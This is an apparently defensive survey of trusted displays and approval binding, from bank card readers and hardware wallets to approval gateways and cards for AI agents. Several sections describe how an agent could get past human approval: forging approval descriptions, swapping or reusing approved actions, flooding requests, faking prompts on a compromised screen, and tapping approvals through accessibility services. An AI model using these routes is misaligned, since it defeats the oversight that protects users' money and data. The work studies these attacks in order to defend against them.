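In the 2000s, a signing device with a trustworthy display cost $100 or more. European banks adopted a cheaper option, the Chip Authentication Programme (CAP). They gave customers a free handheld reader with a keypad and a small screen, and the customer's existing debit card held the key. The reader has no connection to the computer, so the customer types the transaction details into the reader and copies the code it displays into the computer.

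The specification was secret, so Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Optimised to Fail*, reverse-engineered the British version by recording the traffic between cards and readers and by emulating each. They found that the card computes the code from the customer's entries, a transaction counter and the result of the PIN check, using a key it shares with the bank.

Each bank chose what its customers had to enter. Barclays had them type the payee's account number and the amount. If the user types Alice's account number and 50, the agent can't use the resulting code to send 500 to a stranger. NatWest had customers copy an eight-digit number from its website, made up of four random digits and the last four digits of the payee's account number. The code did not cover the amount, so an agent could have raised a payment to Alice from 50 to 500. It could also have redirected the money to any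 account whose number ended in the same four digits as hers.

Drimer and colleagues blamed most of the faults they found on attempts to save money and typing:

- Barclays' codes contained no random value from the bank. A tampered payment terminal in a shop could collect codes from a customer's card, and a thief could use them later if the customer had not banked online in the meantime.
- NatWest's four random digits had only 10,000 possible values. If a terminal collected 100 codes and the thief then requested 100 challenges from the bank, they would have a 63% chance of finding a match.
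- The card put the payee's account number and the random challenge in the same field. A code for a "test payment" of £0 would therefore also have been valid as an answer to a challenge. The risk was low at the time, because only the Barclays reader accepted a payment of £0 and Barclays did not use challenges, but it was unclear whether this was by design or by accident.
- The Barclays reader asked for the payee's account number with the prompt "REF:", which made it easier for a fake website to talk customers into entering a thief's account.

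The reader also revealed whether a PIN was correct, which helped muggers check that their victims had told the truth.

A German version of the system avoided several of these faults. The number on the bank's website began with a prefix that made the reader prompt for specific items, such as "account number". The prefix was also used to calculate the code, so a code for one purpose could not be used for another. The bank could also include up to seven random digits.

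Because British readers contained no secrets, anyone could write software to do the same job with a card plugged into the computer. Drimer and colleagues expected customers to want this for convenience, but using such software would give any malicious program on the computer access to both the card and the PIN.

### Displaying the payment without typing it

A device that receives the payment details electronically can display them in full without the customer having to type them. *The Zurich Trusted Information Channel* (Weigold, Baentsch and colleagues, 2008) describes IBM's ZTIC, a USB stick with a small display. The device makes its own encrypted connection to the bank and uses the PC only to relay data.

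The customer uses the bank's website as usual, but all the traffic passes through the stick. According to Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues, who built it, the stick scans the traffic for sensitive operations such as transfers. When it finds one, it pauses the connection, shows the important details and waits for the customer to press OK or Cancel. If the agent changes a €50 payment to Alice into a €500 payment to a stranger, the stick displays the €500 payment because that is what it is about to send.

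The bank didn't have to change its software, but the stick has to recognize payments in ordinary web traffic, so a redesigned website could presumably make it miss one. Finextra's *UBS rolls out IBM ZTIC security hardware to online customers* reported that the Swiss bank UBS was the first to deploy the stick. UBS gave it to companies for free and charged private customers 65 Swiss francs.

Optical codes can send a transaction to the device without a cable. *New system to combat online banking fraud*, from the University of Cambridge, describes Cronto, a company whose system uses such codes. The bank's website shows the payment encoded as a pattern of coloured dots. The customer scans the pattern with a phone app or a separate reader, which decodes it and displays the payment. As with the signed QR codes described earlier, the laptop only carries the data. German banks offer similar codes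 under the name photoTAN. Drimer and colleagues recommended Cronto's approach as a way to show full details without typing, though one of them, Murdoch, worked part-time for the company.

Since September 2019, European law (Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389) has required that anyone making a remote electronic payment be able to see the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. NatWest's old challenge would not meet this requirement because it left out the amount.

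This rule, called dynamic linking, prevents the agent from making the €500 payment with a code issued for €50 to Alice. But the agent could request a code for the €500 payment and display "€50 to Alice" beside the box where the user enters the code. The regulation therefore also requires payment providers to protect the authenticity of the details they display. It does not require a separate device, so one phone may run both the banking app and the approval app if the provider keeps the two apart and guards against tampering.

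### Security keys confirm presence

A security key, such as a YubiKey, plugs into a computer or taps against it. It creates a separate key pair for each service, keeps the private key in secure hardware, and can prove its origin with a certificate from the manufacturer. The user touches the key to approve a signature. Software cannot fake the touch, so the signature shows that a person was present.

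A security key's signature doesn't show the service what the person thought they were approving. Security keys use WebAuthn, a web standard designed for logging in. The service sends a challenge, normally a fresh random value, and the key signs it to show that the response is new. Nobody needs to read the random value, so a key for logging in doesn't need a screen.

A bank could put the payee and amount into the challenge so that the signature covers them. But the user would still have to read them on the laptop, so touching the key would be no safer than pressing a button on any other device without a display. Breckenridge and colleagues note that formal security analyses of these keys exclude compromised computers and treat the user's approval as a one-bit gesture.

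WebAuthn also allows devices that display the transaction. One is the Talisman, a token made by Wultra, which has its own screen and keypad. The bank encodes the payment in the challenge, the token displays it, and the user enters a PIN on the token to sign. Banks and other businesses issue the token to their own customers, so a private user can't simply adopt it for every service.

### Android Protected Confirmation

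Phones have good screens, but the operating system and apps control what they show. Google tried to solve this with Protected Confirmation, available on supported phones from Android 9. A small program called Trusted UI ran in an isolated part of the phone's processor and displayed the request. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the result was reliable even if an attacker had compromised Android or its kernel, the core of the operating system.

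Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* explains how this tied the displayed text to a signature. For a payment, the process would be:

1. The bank's app gives Trusted UI the text to display, along with any extra data.
2. Trusted UI shows the text, and the user confirms it.
3. Trusted UI returns a record containing both the text and the extra data, and the phone signs it.
4. The bank checks the signature, the certificates behind the key, and a flag showing that the key requires a trusted confirmation.

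An agent in control of Android could ask Trusted UI to display "€50 to Alice", but the signed record would contain those words, so the bank could refuse to accept it as confirmation of a €500 payment. The bank would have to read the payee and amount from the displayed text, because the agent could put the €500 payment in the extra data, which the user doesn't see.

Google abandoned the feature because costs were high for phone makers and app developers showed little interest, according to OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of the change to Android's code. Each manufacturer had to maintain its own display code in the isolated part of the processor, because no common version was possible. According to the note, the alternatives, such as keys that require a fingerprint, are less secure but more widely available. Breckenridge and colleagues would like Google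 to bring the feature back, or Apple to build an equivalent.

### Which devices pass

Breckenridge and colleagues assessed ten types of device and app by their display, input and key. They call a display trusted if the agent can't imitate or cover a request on it, and private if the agent can't read it. An input is trusted if software can't operate it. A typical device needs a trusted display, a trusted button and an attested key to satisfy the two conditions from the previous section. As before, a device rated "weak" works only if the user cooperates, and one rated "strong" works whatever the user does.

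| Device or app | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman | Strong | Shows the action on its own screen and signs after a PIN on its own keypad |
| Ledger Nano X | Strong, with a special app | Has its own screen and buttons and a key that never leaves its secure chip |
| Ledger Flex or Stax | Strong, with a special app | As for the Nano X, but with a touchscreen that the secure chip controls |
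| Bank card reader, with details typed in | Weak | The user could leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN |
| Countersign phone app | Strong | Combines a checked app, a fingerprint or face scan and an attested key |
| Security key without a screen | Fails | The computer chooses what the user sees |
| World app | Fails | The proof doesn't cover the description on the screen, and software can fake the tap |
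| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Fails | The service can't verify where the key came from |
| App that generates login codes | Fails | The agent can copy the secret during set-up, and the codes aren't tied to an action |
| Code sent by text or email | Fails | The agent may be able to read it, and the code arrives without a trusted display |

The list leaves out ZTIC and Cronto's readers. The researchers' own app is the only phone app that passes. The World app lets people prove they are human after an iris scan. Its makers also offer it for approving agents' actions, but the description it displays comes from the agent. A draft specification would fix the problem with approving by tap by recording whether the phone made a biometric check.

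The ratings depend on what a service can verify, so a device that fails may still offer some protection. Duo Mobile shows the action and can require a fingerprint. It fails because the user activates it with a code shown on the computer, which an agent could read and use to enrol its own key. If the user activated the app before giving an agent access to the computer, the app would probably reveal the €500 payment to them. The service would have to trust Duo to display the right text and report the user's answer honestly, and would have no proof of approval to show anyone else. The service would also have to disable the fallback options, since the agent could use a text message to bypass the app.

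### Countersign on phones and hardware wallets

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that existing hardware can meet their requirements. It displays the service's request as text and signs exactly that text once the user confirms. The service software has about 1,000 lines of code, and each of the Android, iPhone and Ledger apps has about 150. The researchers tested all three apps on real devices, from enrolment to approval, but did not study how well people used them.

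On Android, attestation shows that every use of the signing key requires a biometric check such as a fingerprint. The sensor sends its reading directly to the phone's secure hardware, so an agent can't fake it in software. However, the hardware checks only that the fingerprint matches and has no record of the text on the screen.

Countersign relies on the phone's operating system to ensure that the phone signs the text the user sees. For every approval, the service requests a signed report from Google on whether the phone runs an unmodified version of Android and the genuine Countersign app. The app also blocks other apps from drawing over its approval screen and checks that nothing is covering it. Under these conditions, the displayed text and the signed text should be the same.

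If an attacker compromises Android's kernel, the app could display "€50 to Alice" and use the fingerprint to sign the €500 request. Google's report might not reveal this, because Android checks its system's integrity when the phone starts. A later attack could go unnoticed until the next restart.

iPhones provide less evidence. Apple can confirm that the app is genuine, but not that the operating system is intact, and it can't certify that the signing key requires Face ID or a fingerprint. The service has to take the app's word for the biometric check and assume that nobody has removed the phone's built-in restrictions ("jailbroken" it). In one respect iPhones are simpler, as iOS doesn't let apps draw over each other.

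The Ledger version doesn't depend on any of these assumptions about a phone. Ledger makes hardware wallets, small devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. A secure chip runs the app and either controls the screen and buttons itself or checks the software of the component that controls them. To approve an action, the user presses both buttons on the Nano X or holds a finger on the touchscreen of the larger models. The agent can't run code on the device or read its screen. But the user has to buy a wallet and install a special app, since no app that Ledger distributes provides this kind of approval.

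### When the agent can use the phone

A phone is a poor trusted device if an agent runs on it. Agents often operate phones through accessibility services, which were designed for people who have difficulty using a touchscreen. These services can read the text in any app's window and can tap, swipe and type.

An agent with this access can read a code from a text message or an authenticator app and enter it on the bank's website. If an approval app requires only a tap, the agent can tap "Approve" itself. It can also open its own screen that looks exactly like the bank's. Secret codes and buttons on the phone's display therefore give no protection against such an agent.

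Countersign should still work here because it doesn't depend on keeping the request secret. The agent can read "€500" and the stranger's account number on the approval screen, but it can't supply the fingerprint. The user can then refuse the payment on the same phone the agent is using.

This depends entirely on Android or iOS keeping the agent's app separate from Countersign. Breckenridge and colleagues note that language models have already found and exploited previously unknown flaws in operating systems. A capable agent on the same phone would have more opportunity to attack this separation than one on a laptop. For small payments, a phone with a fingerprint check may be enough, but a company moving millions has good reason to use a separate device.

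### The Bybit theft

Hardware wallets did not prevent the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that attackers took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. No AI agent was involved, but the attackers had the kind of control over the signers' screens that an agent with terminal control would have.

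Bybit kept the money in a "cold" wallet, whose keys are held offline. Any transfer needed approval from at least three people, who prepared and reviewed transactions on a website called Safe. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* reports that the wallet required three of six signers. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last of the three to sign.

CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reported that the attackers had altered the website's code by placing a script directly in Safe's cloud storage. The script changed transactions during signing, but only for certain addresses, including Bybit's, so other customers would have had little reason to notice anything wrong.

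Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* reported that, according to Zhou, all the signers saw the correct address on Safe's genuine website. They believed they were making a routine transfer. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the transaction they signed replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers controlled. The attackers then emptied the wallet. Requiring three signatures did not help because all the signers relied on the same website.

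The altered transaction reached Zhou's Ledger before he signed it. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he said he had not verified the transaction on the device. Cyfrin treats this as the decisive mistake. Trail of Bits puts more weight on blind signing, in which a user approves data that the wallet can't present in a form people understand. The wallet typically shows a digest or raw code instead. Zhou would probably have needed the correct digest from another computer to spot the change, so looking more carefully at the Ledger might not have been enough.

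The wallets had protected their keys, and the signers had pressed the buttons themselves. Like the PalmPilot in 1999, the devices had screens but couldn't show their owners, in a useful form, what they were about to sign.

Wallet makers call the alternative to blind signing "clear signing". Ledger proposed a common format for it, ERC-7730, in 2024. In this format, a file for each blockchain program lists the program's operations and the labels a wallet should display for them. A wallet with the right file can show a payee and an amount, or a warning that the transaction replaces the wallet's own program. Without the file, the user must sign blind. The file also has to be accurate, because a wallet that labelled the Bybit transaction "routine transfer" would have misled the signers just as Safe's website did.

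## Showing the real action and running only that action

Even an uncompromised screen can mislead the approver if its text doesn't match the action. The approver needs an accurate description, and the service must then carry out the action described and no other. Engineers faced both requirements in the 1990s, when governments began to give digital signatures legal force.

### What you see is what you sign

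Germany's *Digital Signature Act* (1997) required signing equipment to warn users before generating a signature and to let them identify the data to be signed. In 1998, the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the general principle.

Ordinary file formats make this hard. *What You See Is What You Sign* (Scheibelhofer, 2001) points out that PDF, Word and web documents mix content with display instructions. A file can contain text in the same colour as the background, or a macro that shows different text at different times. The signature covers the whole file, including parts the signer never saw. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) examines documents whose visible contents can change after signing without invalidating the signature.

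Scheibelhofer proposed separating content from presentation. A sales contract would contain only data, such as the names and the price, and a separate stylesheet would determine how a computer displays it. A trusted authority, perhaps a ministry, would write and sign the stylesheet. Anyone could then write a contract, but the author couldn't influence how it looked to the signer. This is an early form of trusted rendering, and the ERC-7730 files for hardware wallets work in much the same way. The drawback is that it takes a lot of preparation, because each combination of document type and display device needs its own stylesheet.

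Displaying the raw file instead would not remove the need to interpret it. Scheibelhofer notes that even a display of individual bits relies on a convention about which symbol means one and which means zero. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong" for this reason: people sign bits but only ever see one possible presentation of them. They suggest a different requirement. If F_S is the process that displays a document to the signer and F_V the process that displays it to someone checking the signature later, then

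```
F_S(document) ≡ F_V(document)
```

where ≡ stands for "has the same meaning as". This must hold at any later time and on any computer. The two displays needn't look alike. A company can't reject a faxed order just because the print is poor, provided the order is complete and unambiguous.

After the user reads an approval request, a machine usually reads it too, so the text on the user's phone has to match what the bank's software will do.

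Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue in *Robust WYSIWYS* that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle because it is so hard to tell whether anyone has tampered with the machine. Their method applies directly only to plain text in basic ASCII. A payment fits that limit because it is little more than an account number and an amount, but many agent actions are harder to describe in text.

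### Consent integrity

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies the principle to agents that write and run code, and identifies two complications. First, an agent usually writes its own approval request, so the user is relying on a description from the party they are trying to check. In a hardware wallet, a separate chip produces the text on the screen, so an attacker on the computer can't write it. Second, an agent's action may be hard to describe. A wallet can easily decode a simple transaction into a payee and an amount, but an agent's action may be a command that starts a program, opens a network connection or changes a file, with nothing in its wording to reveal the consequences.

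The security company Checkmarx had already shown that attackers could forge these descriptions, an attack it called "Lies-in-the-Loop". According to Weng, the developers who received Checkmarx's report classified the problem as outside their threat models.

Weng's name for the missing property is consent integrity. A system has it if every consequential action meets four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering.** A trusted program between the agent and the computer produces the description from the action itself, without relying on anything the agent wrote.
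2. **Faithfulness.** The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as whether the action sends data over the network, runs downloaded code, reads passwords or keys, destroys data irreversibly, gains extra privileges or writes outside the project's folder.
3. **Trusted path.** The description and the answer travel over a channel where the agent can't draw, cover anything up or answer for the person.
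4. **Binding to execution.** No other action can run under that approval.

The first condition is violated if the laptop shows "Pay €50 to Alice?" in the agent's words, and the fourth is violated if the bank then uses the answer to release €500. Approval-binding, as Breckenridge and colleagues define it, already requires the person to receive and approve the same message the service accepts. Weng's second condition adds that the message must convey what the action does.

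No program can meet that condition for every possible command. Compiled software with no source code is the clearest example, because an analyser may be unable to tell what it will do. Weng therefore defines a weaker form of consent integrity, relative to a particular analyser, that keeps the other three conditions unchanged. The system must show every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract, and anything the analyser can't classify must be labelled uninspectable or high-risk. The aim is to prevent "silent approval bypasses", in which a dangerous action goes ahead with neither the relevant fact nor a warning on the screen.

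### How much an analyser can explain

Weng built a prototype in about 500 lines of Python. It decodes disguised commands, reads the scripts they would run, and tracks which files came from the network. It asks for approval only if it finds a specific danger or can't inspect the action. It hashes the approved action and refuses to run anything with a different hash. Weng assumed but did not build the rest of the design, which consists of the trusted path and a mechanism that intercepts every action the agent takes.

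The prototype performed perfectly on 22 attacks that Weng had constructed, but an earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own test set while missing common abuses. The more informative tests used two public collections written by other people. GTFOBins documents ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages gives examples of their normal use.

| Result | Documented abuses (1,330) | Ordinary commands (28,798) |
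|---|---|---|
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marking the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

The prototype stopped nine in ten abuses, but mostly by marking them "uninspectable" because it couldn't interpret them. It marked 87% of ordinary commands the same way, so a user who saw that label would have learned almost nothing about whether to refuse.

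The abuses were more likely than ordinary commands to pass without a prompt. The prototype has a list of trusted programs whose commands can go ahead if it finds nothing wrong, and every abuse that passed used one of them. GTFOBins probably contains a larger share of these trusted programs than tldr-pages, which covers more than 6,500 tools. Most of the ordinary commands labelled uninspectable were labelled that way only because their program was not on the list.

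The 133 abuses that passed varied in seriousness. Weng counted 85 that wrote to temporary folders, 19 that wrote files inside the project that would be dangerous only if a later step used them, and 8 harmless basic operations. In the remaining 21, a trusted program could do something the analyser didn't know about.

Removing programs from the list would let fewer abuses pass silently but give users even more prompts they couldn't evaluate, while adding programs would do the opposite. Weng cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by extending the prototype to detect more dangerous file operations, but expects this work never to end, since the analyser has to keep up with whatever programs can do. Avoiding this trade-off would probably require watching programs as they run, or limiting what they can do.

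The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs a command first, so it doesn't have to predict the effects. A language model then receives the user's task, the command and a report of what the command did, and the system keeps the changes only if the model allows them. This suits file edits, which a computer can discard, but would not suit a payment that the bank had already sent. Some effects also take time to appear, so the model has to look for anything the command has set up to run later, and its instructions warn that a command isn't necessarily safe just because no network activity was observed.

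If the agent can make payments only through a tool with separate fields for the account and the amount, a trusted program can read those fields and display them instead of inferring the payment's details.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Web forms have such fields, but the page can describe them misleadingly. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page's "Save draft" button submits a form that sends 5,000 to an attacker. The label may mislead the agent, and an approval prompt that repeats the label will pass the false description on to the user.

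Their card takes its information from the form. It has five parts:

- The browser marks which text came from the user's instruction and which came from the web page.
- Just before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the recipient, amount, destination website and any attached file.
- The card shows these details in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't draw, and makes "Deny" the default.
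- Simple rules flag an action as higher risk if its recipient or amount doesn't match the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something.
- The browser records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the request as it leaves, and stops the request if they differ.

The last part addresses the fault that Schläpfer found in a bank's card reader, where an attacker could change the payment after the customer had checked it. The comparison ignores capitalization and spaces in the recipient's name and uses only the digits in an amount. If that means discarding the decimal point, 50.00 and 5000 would count as equal, so a payment system would have to compare amounts as numbers.

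The researchers tested the card on 24 tasks, 13 of them attacks, with five language models and a total of 293 trials:

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Verifiable Action Card without marking where text came from | 0% | 77% |

A prompt based on the page's label was barely better than no prompt. Marking where text came from didn't change how often attacks succeeded once the browser read the form directly. The card also didn't make any legitimate task fail through a wrongful refusal, but users would have had to answer nearly one request per task.

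This experiment used a program in place of human users. When shown the card, the program refused every action the rules had flagged as higher risk. In one attack, the page displayed the recipient the user had named, then swapped in a different one after approval, so only the browser's final comparison stopped the payment. The 0% therefore means that the rules and the comparison together caught every attack the agents attempted. It doesn't show that a person would have refused the flagged actions. With the label-based prompt, the program refused only if the description named an alarming action the user hadn't requested.

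Irshad and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't alter the browser or the operating system. If the agent controlled only the wording of the request, the card would show the €500 payment, but an agent with full control of the laptop could cover the card with one of its own.

### A gateway that runs the stored call

Kodathala and colleagues move both the description and the execution off the agent's computer. Their gateway runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for email, files and payments, so the agent can use these only by sending it a request. A payment goes through six steps:

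1. The agent asks the gateway to pay €500 to a stranger's account. It may add an explanation, such as "€50 to Alice".
2. The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form, leaving out the explanation, and computes a digest of the result.
3. The gateway's policy allows the payment, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the standard description and gives the agent nothing but a reference number.
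4. The user's phone gets an approval card directly from the gateway, which generates the card from the stored description. The card shows €500 and the stranger's account.
5. If the user agrees, a passkey on the phone signs a value computed from the digest, the reference number and a fresh random number.
6. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway checks that the user has approved the request, marks the approval as used, and makes the payment it stored in step 3.

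The agent can't substitute another payment in step 6 because the gateway doesn't take the payment details from the agent a second time. If the agent sends new details anyway and their digest differs, the gateway runs nothing.

The standard form in step 2 ensures that the card, the signature and the payment all refer to the same thing. Without it, the code that writes the card might read the amount from one field while the code that makes the payment reads it from another. The gateway rejects requests with fields that aren't on the tool's permitted list. A request can contain at most one amount and one currency. File paths and email addresses have a standard spelling, so two ways of writing the same address don't look like different recipients.

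The card must never look the same for two different actions. It therefore names every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible, and distinguishes numbers from text that looks like numbers. Labels chosen by the agent appear in a separate section, so the user can't mistake them for the gateway's own. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box marked "untrusted". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that approval screens also repeat the user's original restriction word for word and show clearly where evidence is missing.

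Existing software often lacks these safeguards. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval forms in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, because the software displayed whatever text it received. (The standard advises developers to handle sensitive requests in a different way.)

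They also examined ten software frameworks for building agents, and in eight set-ups they could test whether an approval applied only to a specific action. Three ran only the approved action, and one gave partial protection. In the other four, another part of the program, or someone with access to the paused task, could change the action after approval. In five set-ups, restoring an earlier state of the program made an approved action run twice. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and a Microsoft design both bound approvals to actions well, so developers already have designs to copy.

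Some designs bind an approval to more than the contents of a request. *Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes a token for coding agents that also specifies who may use it, in which session and until when. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties the approval to the circumstances in which the person gave it. If a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier, the approval is no longer valid, even though the payment hasn't changed.

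### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues checked the gateway's design with Tamarin for any number of sessions. They tested 53 statements about the gateway and several weaker designs, and each turned out true or false as they expected. The main guarantee is that if the gateway executes an action after an approval, the user approved that same action beforehand. It depends on three hypotheses, which they removed one at a time:

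| Hypothesis | What goes wrong without it | What remains true |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted part of the card | The agent can win approval for a €500 payment by describing it as €50 | The phone's signature covers the €500 payment |
| Only the phone's owner can enrol the first key | The agent can enrol its own key and approve its own requests | Each approval leads to at most one execution |
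| The approval page shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign | The page can show one action and get a signature for another | The signature proves which action the phone signed |

The last hypothesis is necessary because passkey hardware doesn't display what it signs. An agent can't exploit this gap on its own, since the page comes from the gateway, but someone who took over the gateway's website could. In a dispute, the signature would prove that the user's phone had signed a request for €500, but we would have to trust the website to conclude that the user had seen "€500".

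### Forged descriptions

No people took part in the tests of the gateway either. Kodathala and colleagues used language models and simulated approvers that followed fixed rules or made mistakes at assumed rates. The results can show which information reaches an approver and what an approver who decides in a given way would do with it, but not how often people would notice an attack.

One set of tests used AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for measuring whether planted instructions can redirect an agent. The researchers combined its tasks and planted instructions into 609 pairs. In each, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting the attacker's action. The figures below are the proportions of attacks that succeeded:

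| Simulated approver | Description written by the agent | Trusted card | Trusted card without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the request with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it is visible | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The trusted card stopped nearly all the attacks for the approver that compared the request with the task. In the banking tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 0.67 to zero. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. This approver compared the whole card with a correct version generated by the gateway, so it did better than any person could be expected to.

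The card gave no protection to an approver that believed the agent's explanation, even though the correct details were on the same screen. Removing the explanation solved most of the problem. On this evidence, an approval screen for payments would be safer without any text from the agent, unless the user needs it.

Many bank devices show only a payee and an amount. This was less effective than showing the full card for the wider range of actions in AgentDojo. When descriptions were honest and the approver sometimes overlooked differences, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the limited display and 6% with the full card. An email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient, and a bank's card reader would show neither.

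Binding each approval to one action gave more predictable protection because it didn't depend on the approver. An agent that swapped the action after approval, or used the same approval twice, succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session and failed every time when the gateway bound it to a single action.

### Language models as approvers

Some agents, such as Claude Code in its automatic mode, already send approval requests to a language model. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies the user's original request and asked them to approve or refuse each of 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that looked slightly suspicious. Each model saw every action in three forms: with only the agent's description, with the trusted card, and with the card minus the agent's explanation.

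The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. Every model improved with the card, and the worst refused 90% of attacks. In one example, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent had secretly added a second recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description, which didn't mention the second recipient, but refused it when they saw the card.

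More capable models would not have done much better with the agent's description in cases like this, because it contained no sign of an attack. Some descriptions were word for word the same for an attack and a harmless action. However, the models caught 96% of attacks that used look-alike web addresses, because the agent repeated the suspicious address in its own text.

The models also refused 0.16 of the harmless actions when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw only the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholder text, such as "<report placeholder>", for the bodies of emails and files, and it appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder, and a model was arguably right to object to sending a placeholder instead of a report. Without these cases, the rate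 would have been about 0.02. The placeholders can't explain the improvement in catching attacks. Even if every attack refusal that cited a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 0.92 of the attacks.

The models used the card well even with the agent's explanation beside it, unlike the simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

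With the card, they caught the fewest attacks (88%) when the attacker replaced a detail with a plausible alternative. Sambrook and Sovio's model had a harder version of the same task, and it approved every substitute document with a believable file name. A model can compare a card with the user's request, but it can't detect a wrong account number if the request didn't include the right one.

The test also gave each model the user's request exactly as typed. A real system would have to get that text without passing it through the agent, which could otherwise change "€50 to Alice" to match the payment it was about to make.

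### Why the second device made no difference

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version of the gateway that showed the trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or signature. It matched the full design's performance in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 comparisons on other attacks.

The three exceptions arose from the "allow similar" option, not from the phone. Only the full design let users tick this option, which lets the agent repeat an action within limits. The gateway fixes the recipient and lets only details such as the amount vary, up to a cap. For an approver that sometimes missed a changed recipient, the option reduced one attack's success rate from 0.20 to zero. For an approver that often agreed without reading, it raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70, because a single careless approval also covered later actions.

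The phone made no measurable difference because none of the simulated agents took control of the computer's display, so the card on the laptop was always genuine. An agent that controlled the terminal could replace the card with "€50 to Alice" or click the button itself, and the version without a phone would have no defence. But the result suggests that a trusted card on the laptop may be enough against an agent that controls only the wording.

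Kodathala and colleagues recommend a second device when the agent may have compromised the computer, or when someone may later need proof of the approval. Unlike a click on the laptop, the phone's signature provides that proof.

### Repeated requests

An agent can also keep asking for approval until the user makes a mistake. With no limit on requests, this succeeded every time against the simulated approver that sometimes overlooked details. The gateway limits an agent to one pending request per session and six requests a minute, and locks it out after three refusals. With these limits, the agent still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, depending on the policy.

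The limits reduce the number of attempts, but each attempt can still succeed. Suppose an approver misses one false request in five, which is one of the error rates the researchers assumed. An agent with three attempts will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Allowing only one attempt would lower this to 0.20 but also lock out an agent after an innocent mistake.

A better signature or a longer digest would not help, because the approver did agree to the request. The researchers could test for flooding in seven set-ups, and none of them limited the number of requests. In five of the frameworks, an agent could raise 20 at once.

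Asking for approval less often might help if people become careless after too many prompts. In a simulation of ten-task sessions, each prompt made the simulated user more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most successful attacks in the last case used actions that no longer required approval. The ranking changed under different assumptions about how quickly people tire, so these figures aren't enough to decide how often a real system should ask.

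## How well people compare strings and read requests

The researchers chose the error rates for the simulated approvers in the gateway tests. Experiments have measured people's error rates, but mostly for comparing two strings, which is simpler than judging a payment. The results range from nobody accepting a false string in one study to most people accepting one in the worst version of another. Much of this variation seems to come from how alike the strings were and whether people expected an attack.

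### Six digits

The short strings used for pairing devices are the easiest to compare. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie, 2023) summarizes an experiment by Kainda and others in which 30 people compared six-digit numbers. Nobody accepted a pair that didn't match, but participants rejected 3.3% of matching pairs. The median comparison took five seconds.

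Thirty people are too few to show that errors are rare. If people missed one false pair in ten, a group of 30 who each saw one false pair would still catch them all about 4% of the time. Even a 1% error rate would matter far more than the cryptography, because it would give an attacker one chance in a hundred, while a 20-bit string is supposed to allow one in a million.

Turner and colleagues note that comparing numbers was consistently faster and led to fewer serious errors than other ways of pairing devices. In their 2009 study of pairing between two people, Kumar and colleagues left out comparing two series of beeps, because earlier participants had found it annoying and made many mistakes. They also left out comparing pictures, because two people would have to hold their phones side by side or swap them, and most of the people they surveyed were unwilling to hand over their phone even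 briefly. A customer enrolling a phone at a bank counter would probably feel the same, which favours a string that the customer can read out.

Reading strings aloud has drawbacks besides the risk of a forged voice. In an experiment reported in *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints* (2021), 62 people compared strings of words either by eye or by ear. According to Turner and colleagues, those who compared by eye raised fewer false alarms.

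### Near matches

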